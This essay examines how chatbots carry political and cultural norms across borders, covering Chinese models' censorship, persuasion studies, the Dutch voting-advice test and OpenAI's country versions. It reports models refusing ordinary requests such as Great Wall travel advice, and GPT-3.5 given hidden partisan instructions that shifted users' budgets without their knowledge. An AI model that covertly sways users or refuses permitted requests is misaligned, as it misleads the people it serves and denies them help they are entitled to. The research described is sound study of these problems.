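Chinese law requires companies to restrict political content, while no general law in the United States does. In China, generative AI services must register with the authorities before they launch publicly, and 611 had done so by November 2025, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, an article from CEIAS, a Central European research institute on Asia.

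*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) compared four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) with five American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 2). Pan and Xu tested DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025 and the others in 2023. Their 145 questions covered events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and subjects of Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They generally asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations.

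When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it contained none of the essential facts. For Gao Yu, for example, the essential facts were that she is a journalist and that the Chinese authorities arrested her. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were in the same range as the GPT models, at about 8%, although BaiChuan may have made fewer errors partly because it refused to answer so often.

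Some of the inaccurate answers denied the premise of the question. One model replied that there was no official information in China identifying Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others omitted the main point. One account of internet censorship did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A few were invented. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

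### Does the model know the answer?

A model might call Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist because its developer trained it to avoid discussing him, or because its training data contained too little about him after censors removed so much from the Chinese web. Censorship would still be a cause in the second case, but the model would have inherited its effects from the data. Pan and Xu made several comparisons to see whether such gaps in the data could explain their results.

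The researchers first repeated the questions in English for every model except Ernie Bot, which did not support English. If missing Chinese text were the main cause of the refusals, the Chinese models should have answered far more questions in English. They refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This is good evidence that gaps in Chinese-language text do not fully explain the refusals, though a company may also have removed sensitive material from its English training text.

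Pan and Xu then looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions about topics that people in China can discuss publicly. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller for these questions, which counts against the idea that the Chinese models were just less capable or more reluctant to discuss politics. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the gap came from missing training text. Pan and Xu had checked that information on these topics was available on Baidu's censored search engine, so Chinese developers would have had plenty of text about them.

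Of the Chinese models in the study, ChatGLM had by far the lowest refusal rate and was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu call this suggestive evidence of the law's influence, but not proof, because ChatGLM also had academic origins. They present the study as observational. It shows a pattern that fits legal pressure but does not establish that the law caused it.

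The refusal count also mixes ignorance with unwillingness, because it included short answers with phrases such as "I do not know" as well as "sorry" and "I cannot". Comparing an open model's base version with the finished assistant would help separate the two. If the base version correctly completes a sentence about Liu Xiaobo but the assistant calls him a Japanese scientist, the knowledge was there and post-training suppressed it. To show that the law was the reason, researchers would also need evidence of what regulators had demanded, or a version that the same company had trained for a market without such rules.

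More recent models still treat China differently. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares requests about China with requests about foreign counterparts, all in English. DeepSeek refused 90.3% of the requests about China and 11.1% of the others. The figures were 84.7% and 11.1% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 70.8% and 12.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. General caution about politics can't explain differences this large. Concern for users' safety could explain part of them if the foreign cases were less dangerous. But it poorly explains refusals to give basic facts about a dissident, which are no more dangerous for a user in Toronto to know than facts about any other prisoner.

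The law leaves companies some choice in how they comply, which may be why Ozerov found Chinese models that openly criticise the government. Some companies also censor with filters outside the model. When Pan and Xu tried Ernie Bot's public app, certain questions made it suggest a change of topic and erase the conversation. Someone who downloads an open Chinese model avoids these filters, but not restrictions the developer trained into the model.

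Restrictions can also affect questions that censors would not have had in mind. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about Mutianyu, a popular section of the Great Wall. They suspect that a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong triggered the refusal. Companies have good reason to block too much, because Chinese regulators can fine them or shut them down for letting forbidden content through, while a needless refusal does little more than annoy a user.

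## What the answers do to users outside the United States

The norms a model has picked up affect people in other countries only if those people use it and its answers change what they write, think or do. Most of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States. Adam Fry, who heads consumer products at OpenAI, said on 2 November 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. Even if all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States used ChatGPT every week, more than 70% of its users would live elsewhere, so the real share must be higher.

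DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users. One company's training decisions thus reach about one in seven people in the world, and only about one in twelve of these users pays. Free users often get a cheaper model than paying ones, so tests of a company's best model may not reflect the answers most users see.

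Competitors slowed OpenAI's growth enough for it to miss its goal of a billion users by early 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In mainland China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, people mainly use Chinese chatbots. The use of Chinese models elsewhere is harder to measure, because anyone can download many of them and build a service on them, and that service's users may never learn which model is behind it. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, observes in *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) that China and the United States both want their own models, and the values embedded in them, to become the world standard.

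Far fewer people turn to chatbots for politics. In the Dutch report, 5% of the population and 11% of 18- to 34-year-olds use them for news. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, found that about one in ten citizens were likely to ask AI for voting advice, and that 84.2% of those aged 55 and over were not. But a chatbot's lean can also reach people who never ask about politics, for instance when it helps them write an e-mail or gives feedback on a business plan. Claude tends to give such feedback more warmly in Hindi than in Russian.

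### Indian writers with American suggestions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an e-mail asking the boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions from GPT-4o. When these writers paused for a tenth of a second, up to ten words appeared in grey, which they could accept with the Tab key or ignore by typing on. Many e-mail programs offer suggestions this way, and unlike chatbots, they give users no chance to explain where they live.

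Indians let the model write 53% of their final text on average, and Americans 42%. To see whether the two groups' writing became more alike, the researchers converted each text into 3,072 numbers that capture its content and style, then calculated the cosine similarity between every Indian text and every American text on the same topic. Average similarity rose from 0.48 without the model's suggestions to 0.54 with them. The study overstates the result by reporting it as overwhelmingly significant, because its thousands of comparisons reuse the same 472 texts.

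A second test avoids that problem. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to guess whether an Indian or an American had written a text. It was right 90.6% of the time for texts written without suggestions and 83.5% for texts written with them. For the leave requests alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, barely better than the 55% it would get by always guessing "Indian". Leave requests seldom mention food or festivals, so the suggestions must have changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. Better grammar doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, since a grammar checker showed that errors fell similarly in both groups.

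The content changed too, though less than Agarwal and colleagues suggest. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without help described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and worshipping cows. Another, writing with suggestions, produced a text about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth" that would suit almost any holiday. The researchers state that details such as firecrackers disappeared from the assisted texts, but the assisted example they print mentions fireworks and oil lamps. The assisted text on biryani describes "rich flavors" and leaves out the pickle and chutney, but it names a regional variety.

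GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first for the food and Christmas first for the festival. Sushi appeared in three of the texts Indians wrote with suggestions and in none of those they wrote without them. Christmas barely rose, from 12.5% without suggestions to 13.9% with them. The share of Indians who chose an Indian public figure was 44% with suggestions and 54% without, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups this small. So most people ignored the suggestion and wrote about what they liked.

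Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted texts from one country with unassisted texts from the other, and found that GPT-4o's suggestions moved Indians towards Americans' natural style more than they moved Americans towards Indians'. Both effects were small (0.22 and 0.12 standard deviations). Indians had also accepted more of the model's words, which might by itself have moved them further. Texts within each country became more alike too, so some of the change is a general loss of variety. It would help to repeat the experiment with a model trained mainly on Indian English. If Americans then drifted towards Indian style, the direction of the shift would clearly depend on the model.

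With suggestions, Indians finished in 35% less time (180 seconds instead of 278) and Americans in 30% less (161 instead of 232). The gap between the two savings was not significant, so they don't support the claim in the study's summary that the suggestions made Americans more efficient than Indians. That claim rests on another measure, writing speed divided by the number of accepted suggestions. Indians score lower on it partly because they wrote more slowly to begin with and accepted more suggestions. A modest difference in editing is better evidence that Indians had extra work. They changed or deleted an accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their texts, compared with 59.4% for Americans.

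### Budgets after a talk with a biased model

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on whether a chatbot can change people's minds about public spending. In it, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States each acted as a city's mayor and divided leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They then discussed their plan with GPT-3.5 and could revise it. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral, and participants were not told this until the end.

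After an average of about five exchanges, people had moved their budgets towards the model's side, even when they belonged to the opposite party. The largest changes, in percentage points of the budget, were these:

| | Democrats, conservative model | Republicans, liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

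Some of the smaller changes were not clearly different from those after talking with the neutral model, but the overall pattern is strong. In a second task, participants' opinions also moved towards the model's as they learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Most participants just asked what the subject was, much as they would use a search engine.

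The biased models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but brought up different aspects of the subject. The conservative model wrote about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about an equitable society and vulnerable residents. An answer that takes one country's arrangements for granted works similarly, because it too can contain only true statements and still direct attention to some considerations and away from others.

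Still, Fisher and colleagues tested the effects of American left and right bias, not of American and foreign assumptions. Their models were deliberately partisan, probably much more so than an ordinary chatbot. A Spanish official who started from GPT-4o's proposed social budget, which gives pensions a tiny share, might well allocate less to pensions than she had intended, but an experiment on American partisans can't establish that. Researchers could run a simple test of national assumptions by giving Danes an explanation of minimum wages based on either American or Danish institutions, then asking them what Denmark should do.

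In Fisher and colleagues' study, only about 54% of the participants who had talked to a biased model recognised that it was biased, and those who did were influenced about as much as the others. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect an effect of noticing. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, however, found that ChatGPT was less persuasive at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they perceived it as politically biased. This is better evidence of cause, because people were assigned to conditions such as "heavy partisan bias" before the conversation, not asked afterwards whether they had noticed bias. A warning beforehand therefore probably helps, but a Dane who reads an American-framed answer in fluent Danish doesn't get one.

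Chatbots can also influence people without a long or personal conversation. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants, in which just reading a persuasive message written by a model changed people's attitudes to policies such as a carbon tax. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailoring messages to the reader, or delivering them in a back-and-forth exchange, did not make them clearly more persuasive than a generic message. A standard answer that millions of people receive could therefore be about as persuasive as one written for a single voter.

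### Persuasion before three elections

The most direct evidence from outside the United States comes from a December 2025 study in *Nature*, whose senior researchers were David Rand and Gordon Pennycook. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned voters in three countries to chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and measured the voters' preferences before and after on a 100-point scale.

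| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | President, 2024 | Parliament, 2025 | President, 2025 |
| Participants | over 2,300 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Shift among the other side's voters | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump | about 10 points | about 10 points |
| Changed their voting intention | 1 in 25 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

The last row comes from News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* gives the shift towards Trump as 2.3 points, not 1.5. With either figure, the effect was far smaller in the United States than in the other two countries. Even the American effect was roughly four times what researchers measured for campaign advertisements in 2016 and 2020, though Rand said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*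 that it was "not a huge effect".

Canadians and Poles may have moved further because their opinions were less settled. By late 2024, Americans had been arguing about Donald Trump for nine years, whereas Mark Carney in Canada and Karol Nawrocki in Poland were new to electoral politics. Two other results fit this explanation. The largest shift came in a test with 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure about legalising psychedelics, which few people have a fixed view on, and people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. If so, a chatbot's lean should matter most on questions that people have hardly thought about, which include many of the questions they bring to chatbots.

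The models persuaded mainly by making factual claims. When the researchers stopped them from doing so, the effect fell by 78% in Poland and by more than half in Canada. Ethan Porter, a researcher on political communication who took no part in the study, found this reassuring because it means people respond to evidence against their beliefs. But in all three countries, models arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the other side. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a comment quoted by Nature Asia (2025), worry that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". A similar imbalance could arise between countries. If a model has learned a hundred arguments from the American debate on health insurance and five from the Polish one, it will produce the American arguments more easily, whether or not they apply in Poland.

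About a third of the shift remained after a month in the United States, according to News Central TV. In Britain, where Rand and the UK AI Security Institute tested nearly 77,000 people on more than 700 political issues, about half remained. A shift that lasts a month can matter in an election, but measurements after one month don't show what years of daily use would do.

All these models were instructed to persuade, and the participants knew they were talking to an AI. Those in the three-country study also knew that it would try to change their minds, as Nature Asia points out, which could have made them more guarded than ordinary users. But an ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to persuade, and people have to choose to talk to it about politics. The experiments show how a model can influence foreign voters when someone directs it to, but they don't measure the effect of an unintended lean.

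### Fifteen parties, two recommendations

Some voters ask chatbots for advice on how to vote. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) tested four chatbots as voting advisers. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) names them as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Mistral.

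Many Dutch voters use Kieskompas or StemWijzer, online tools that ask for responses to political statements and then show which parties' positions are closest. The authority used statements from both tools to create 1,500 voter profiles, each fitting the positions of a particular party. It gave the profiles to the chatbots, asked for the three best-matching parties and checked whether the advice agreed with the party behind each profile. Given a profile based on the programme of the Christian Democrats (CDA), for example, a chatbot should have named the CDA.

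Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch privacy watchdog, tested chatbots as voting aids. Its press release, *AP warns* (2025), reports that two parties took first place in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one of the chatbots. These were the far-right PVV (30%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025)) and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA (25%). The CDA, the farmers' party BBB, the orthodox Protestant SGP and DENK, which has many supporters with a migrant background, hardly ever came first, even when the profile matched them exactly. The authority describes a vacuum-cleaner effect, in which progressive profiles of every kind ended up with GroenLinks-PvdA and conservative ones with the PVV.

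Opinion polls at the time gave the two parties together just over a third of the vote, according to Torre News' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning*. The polls are an imperfect benchmark because the profiles represented parties rather than the electorate. If the authority had divided the profiles evenly among the 15 parties in parliament, the two parties should have come first for about 13% of them, and the distortion would be even larger than the polls suggest.

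The test can't confirm that the models were applying an American view of politics, with one party for the left and one for the right. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA had come first and second in the previous Dutch election, in 2023, so the models may have favoured the parties mentioned most in their training text. But they also ranked the VVD first much less often, although this centre-right party finished a close third in 2023, had led the government for the 13 years before that, and has presumably been written about a great deal. In Japan in February 2026, models made a different error that hardly resembles an American two-party choice, sending left-leaning voters to the small Communist Party. Running the Dutch test in Denmark and Germany would show whether chatbots also reduce those parliaments to two parties, and whether they choose the largest ones or those furthest apart.

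The cause makes little difference to the voter. A conservative Protestant who follows the advice votes for a party whose programme differs from hers on many points. She can't check how the chatbot arrived at that advice, whereas Kieskompas and StemWijzer show where each party stands. But the authority measured only the advice, and nobody knows how many people followed it. D66, a centrist party that the chatbots seldom put first, later won the most votes.

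A chatbot can also help voters when it has a narrower job. *Enhancing Voter Decision-Making* compared an ordinary voting aid with versions that included a chatbot. People with the chatbot found the tool more useful, felt better informed and took a side on more of its statements. They mostly asked the chatbot for arguments and for information about the current situation. Both depend heavily on the country, so even this narrower job requires knowledge of the local debate.

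### From a month to a generation

Agarwal and colleagues fear "cultural imperialism", in which widely used models gradually replace other cultures' ways of expressing themselves with Western ones. For this to happen, people would have to accept a model's wording and assumptions, publish the results and influence others who read them. Developers would then train new models on that text, which would strengthen the original Western lean. Parts of this are already happening. Indian writers accepted the suggestions, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that AI-generated material takes up more and more space on social media and Wikipedia.

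Any lasting convergence in what users write or believe is conjecture. The Indian participants wrote four short texts in one sitting, and the researchers did not check whether they wrote any differently the next day without suggestions. Fisher and colleagues measured participants' budget choices only minutes after the conversation. To test for lasting convergence, researchers would have to follow people in several countries for years. Ideally, they would give a random half a model adapted to their country and compare what both halves write and believe without a model's help.

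Convergence will probably be weaker than Agarwal and colleagues fear. People outside the United States have watched American films for a century and used American search engines for more than twenty years. Norwegians have done plenty of both, and they still divide money between strangers much more equally than Americans do. Chatbots add another foreign influence, but schools, families, and news coverage of their own country's politics also shape people's views.

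But an influence can matter even if national differences persist. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of the television channel Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican, even though they had other channels to watch. A chatbot is also harder to recognise as foreign than a film. Danish viewers can tell that a Hollywood courtroom isn't Danish, but a fluent answer in Danish about employment law may give no sign of its origin, and readers can't discount it as foreign if they don't know that it is.

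For some users, a chatbot is valuable because its view is foreign. When Pan and Xu asked politically sensitive questions in Chinese, American models seldom refused to answer, while Chinese models refused far more often. Someone whose newspapers are not allowed to mention Liu Xiaobo can learn who he was from an American model, if they can reach one and it answers. But some American models may not help the same person with a flyer against Xi Jinping. A Dane has much less to gain, because Danish newspapers already print things that Danish politicians dislike, and an answer based on American labour law gives her nothing she was missing.

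## Who sets the norms: country versions, national models and government rules

A chatbot would serve Danes better if it described Danish labour law accurately and didn't apply American standards to it, but someone has to decide what such a chatbot should contain. An American company can adapt its global model for Denmark, Denmark can pay for its own model, or a government can write rules for every chatbot on its market.

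OpenAI has gone furthest with the first approach, adapting one general model to a country's language, law and customs, which it calls localisation. In *Introducing OpenAI for Countries* (2025), it offered governments a customised ChatGPT for their citizens, along with local data centres and a start-up fund. It described the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", in coordination with the US government. Its examples of democratic principles include people's freedom to choose how they use AI, limits on governments using AI to amass control, and a free market. Many Danes and Germans would not list a free market as a principle of democracy, though most do not object to free competition. The programme therefore includes some of OpenAI's own values, even though it is meant to adapt ChatGPT to other countries.

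### What OpenAI will and won't change

In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026), OpenAI argues that few countries can build the most capable models themselves, so most will need to adapt someone else's. OpenAI limits this adaptation by requiring every local version of its models to follow the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants them to behave.

| Part of the answer | OpenAI's policy |
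|---|---|
| Language, accent and tone | May change |
| School curriculum and teaching methods | May change, as in the Estonian pilot |
| Content that local law forbids | May be left out, with a notice in the answer |
| Added content | Allowed, with a notice |
| The facts and the balance between them | May not change |
| Help with persecution, mass surveillance, terrorism or other severe harm | Never allowed |

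The last row comes from OpenAI's "red lines," which also forbid using its models to manipulate or exclude people on a large scale or to erode their participation in civic life. A government could therefore ask for a version that speaks its dialect, but not one that helps it track down its critics.

The notice must state what type of information was removed and why, without revealing the information itself. This is much better than a silent omission, because an Emirati who reads that the law prevented part of an answer knows there is something to look for elsewhere. Someone who reads an account of Chinese internet censorship that leaves out the Great Firewall gets no such hint.

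But the promise applies only to content left out "due to legal requirements", which might not include something a ministry merely asked for. OpenAI's red lines cover every deployment, but it makes its promises about notices and balance for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Those two promises might not cover a version that a government runs for its own officials.

Telling users what has been left out is also technically harder when a model is adapted through post-training. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses extra post-training because retraining its models for each country would cost too much. A filter can add a notice whenever it deletes a paragraph, but a model post-trained not to bring up a subject keeps no record of what it would otherwise have written. OpenAI would have to train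 the model to give notices too, and check that it does.

### Same-sex marriage in Tallinn and Abu Dhabi

OpenAI wants local versions to reflect "cultural norms and values" without changing the substance or balance of the facts. Users in Estonia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) might both ask whether same-sex couples should be allowed to marry. Estonia has allowed it since 2024, while same-sex relationships are illegal in the UAE.

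Local versions can explain each country's law. They can also address the Emirati more formally and discuss Islamic legal arguments in more depth, which few Estonians would have in mind. These changes are consistent with the policy as long as the answers still include the other arguments.

The conflict starts with the order of the arguments and the space each one gets. Two versions could contain the same facts, but one might open with religious objections and introduce equality as a Western idea, while the other opens with equality and treats the objections as something to be explained. The policy protects the balance of facts, and most of the disagreement here isn't about facts. The Model Spec also calls for an objective point of view, with a fair account of the significant positions, but evidence can't determine how much weight a religious duty deserves against a claim to equal treatment.

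If OpenAI applies that principle strictly, both users get the same arguments in the same proportions, and local values affect little beyond tone and examples. On a moral question like this one, a country version can give local values more weight only if OpenAI applies the principle loosely and lets the balance differ from the global answer.

The minimum wage is an easier case, but it shows that OpenAI needs to be clearer about "substance". A good Danish version would start with collective agreements and mention a legal minimum as something other countries have. This would rightly change much of the substance of an American answer. Presumably OpenAI means that versions for different countries can include different facts but must not contradict each other about what is true.

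Outsiders could test whether OpenAI follows the policy by asking the global and local versions the same contested questions in the same language. Readers from both countries, without being told which version gave each answer, would record which arguments appear, in what order and at what length. The testers would need access to the local version, which a government may not give them.

### Estonia's school version

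The Estonian pilot is further along than any other country version OpenAI has described. In February 2025, Estonia agreed to bring ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities, to all its secondary students and teachers (Fintech Baltic, 2026). The AI Leap foundation runs the programme. A year later, OpenAI was testing a version that follows the Estonian curriculum and teaching methods.

In May 2026 Estonia's education minister, Kristina Kallas, said that about half of the country's 20,000 upper-secondary students were using a new learning platform developed with OpenAI, and that the rest would join over the summer. The same month, OpenAI said in *The next phase of OpenAI's Education for Countries* (2026) that ChatGPT Edu had reached over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers, and that the next phase would include localising the tools. Many students had evidently started with the general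 product. The programme has since expanded to vocational schools. Its director, Ivo Visak, knew of no vocational school that did not want to join, according to *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht.

*OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report OpenAI published in November, reports that students initially rated the app 3.07 out of 5. The share who would advise others against it was 27.5 percentage points higher than the share who would recommend it. Only 182 users answered, under 1% of the students, so the score may reflect who replied more than how good the app is. The report contains no results on learning yet, which OpenAI is studying with the University of Tartu and Stanford.

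AI Leap also commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to analyse the risks. One of the 12 risks the centre identified concerns the future of the Estonian language and culture, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026). The centre concluded that AI can strengthen Estonian education only if educational aims direct the technology. AI Leap stresses that the risks are scenarios and may never materialise.

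A curriculum contains norms too, most obviously in history. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, while Russia's government maintains that Estonia joined legally. A chatbot would give the same answer here whether it followed the curriculum or the evidence, because Soviet troops were already in the country when Estonians elected the parliament that asked to join, and the authorities let only approved candidates stand. An Estonian answer about whether Soviet war memorials should stay up would be harder to write, since about a fifth of the population is ethnically Russian and opinion divides partly along ethnic lines.

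User ratings and exam results would not show how the app handles such a question. In its November report, OpenAI advises governments to commission independent evaluations that the supplier can't veto. These evaluations could include contested questions as well as test scores.

Estonia is small, and other countries in the school programme have far more users. According to OpenAI's May update, over a million students in Jordan have used Siraj, an AI teaching assistant. Jordanians were furthest from GPT-4o's default answers on the World Values Survey's map, so Jordan is where it would be most useful to know how localisation affects a model's values.

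### The version for the Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti reported in Semafor that the company was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a ChatGPT for the UAE. The group's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser. OpenAI officials said the version was for the government's use. It would be fluent in the local dialect of Arabic and might restrict some content. An unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot's political line would be consistent with the monarchy's.

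That hope would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule on balance, if the rule covers a government version at all. Only a single source described what one side wanted, and the details were still undecided. Everyone else in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT, with a notice where Emirati law prohibits an answer.

The two sides have signed several agreements since then, but the public accounts don't mention this version. In August 2026 OpenAI began running a model inside the country for business customers. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* notes that this worked only with GPT-5.2, by then an older model. Running a model on local hardware affects where customers' data goes and which laws apply to it, but doesn't change the values in the answers.

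Four more agreements followed on 2 November, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Abu Dhabi's crown prince. One is a five-year agreement with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. I found no mention of an Emirati ChatGPT in either the state news agency's text in Gulf News, *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), or Stanciuc's independent report, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026). The project may have been dropped, delayed or absorbed into something else, and the five-year agreement is broad enough to include it.

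Another of the agreements shows a less contentious way to localise. Abu Dhabi's government is converting some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can read, to help officials check permit applications. The first pilot, on food imports, is already running. Every assessment can be traced to the rule behind it, and an official makes the final decision. The local content is text the model uses, which anyone with access can check and correct, rather than an attitude added in training. The same method would suit a Dane's question about notice periods but wouldn't help with one about same-sex marriage.

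### Models that countries build themselves

A country that doesn't want to depend on OpenAI's policy can fund its own model. Public or development money has funded three well-known projects of this kind.

| | Apertus | Latam-GPT | SEA-LION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Switzerland | Latin America | Southeast Asia |
| Led by | The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre | CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, with partners in about 15 countries | AI Singapore, a national research programme |
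| Money | Swiss public funds | About $550,000 for the first version, mostly from the regional development bank CAF and CENIA itself | Singapore's government, as part of a S$70 million programme |
| Starting point | Trained from scratch | Meta's Llama | First versions from scratch, later ones from Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen |

The Swiss team released Apertus in September 2025 and published its training data as well as the model. About 40% of the text is in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh. For controversial subjects, the team wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" that draws on traditions such as neutrality, consensus and multilingualism. Training favoured draft answers that fitted the charter, much as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. The team asked a small group of Swiss residents about the charter's principles, and most agreed with them. But people who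 agree that an answer should respect consensus may still disagree about what the answer should say.

CENIA presented Latam-GPT in February 2026. Universities, libraries and public bodies across Latin America contributed text, mostly in Spanish and Portuguese. The model is meant as a base for others to build services on, not as a rival to ChatGPT. SEA-LION's developers also emphasized their training data. About 13% of the first version's data was in Southeast Asian languages, compared with about 0.5% of Llama 2's.

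The number of people who use these models is as hard to establish as the number who use the Chinese models that anyone can download. The Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat, for example, used SEA-LION for their assistant, Sahabat-AI. None of the three models is as widely known as ChatGPT.

The developers' published tests don't show that these models answer questions about values more like local people do. The Swiss team tested Apertus on questions about Switzerland and about everyday life in other cultures, but those questions measure knowledge. For Southeast Asia, the closest thing to a test of values is Kalahi, which researchers built with Filipino native speakers in 2024. It describes everyday situations, and the test-taker picks the response a Filipino would find appropriate. Filipinos chose that response 89% of the time, and the best model chose it 46% of the time. Kalahi doesn't cover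 taxes or welfare.

Switzerland would be an unusually good place for a proper test, because its people vote on policy several times a year. In 2014, 76% of voters rejected a national minimum wage, and in 2020 voters in Geneva approved one for their canton. Researchers could give Apertus and several foreign models the questions from the next few ballots before the votes, so that none could have memorised the results, and then see which model came closest to them.

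Local text may do less than its supporters expect. Vicario and colleagues asked a model moral questions in dozens of languages and found that writing in the local language did not reliably produce local opinions. Waight and colleagues found that where the state controls the press, local text also carries the state's account of itself. SEA-LION's developers, for example, can't collect much Vietnamese news that the Vietnamese authorities have not approved. A region is also a poor substitute for a country. Indonesia is mostly Muslim, Thailand mostly Buddhist and the Philippines mostly Catholic. A Chilean who asks about pensions needs an answer about Chile's private accounts, not an average of Latin America.

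The Saudi model Silma offers some evidence that starting from a foreign model may matter less than one might think, but Buyl and colleagues did not check whether Silma's extra training had moved it towards Saudi opinion.

The UAE is pursuing both approaches at once. According to Arafa (2026), in *Talking your language*, it presented Jais 3, the latest of its own Arabic models, in October 2026. Abu Dhabi's AI university and Inception42 developed the model, which handles dialects from 19 Arab countries. Nine days after the presentation, Inception42 signed the agreement with OpenAI. Farouk Al-Hamzawi, OpenAI's head of business customers in the region, doubts that companies need Arabic models. He told the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *دول الخليج تتبنى نهجاً يقوم على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), that OpenAI's general models do better than most specialised ones on a range of benchmarks. He has a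 product to sell, but he may well be right about performance. Even so, a model that scores higher in Arabic can still give answers about divorce that reflect Dutch views.

### China's required values

Governments can also set norms for models they neither build nor buy. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The official list has twelve values, including prosperity, democracy, freedom, equality, patriotism and friendship. A developer could hardly train a model to reflect the government's norms from that list alone, because people in other countries, such as Sweden, would accept nearly all of these values too.

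The measures ban content that incites people to subvert state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. A technical standard from 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, sets out how companies should check for this. It lists 31 risks, eight of them under core socialist values. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

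The limit on needless refusals covers questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't comply by blocking every question that mentions them. The limit evidently didn't prevent DeepSeek from refusing to give travel advice about the Great Wall, perhaps because a model can pass a test of 500 prepared questions and still fail on others.

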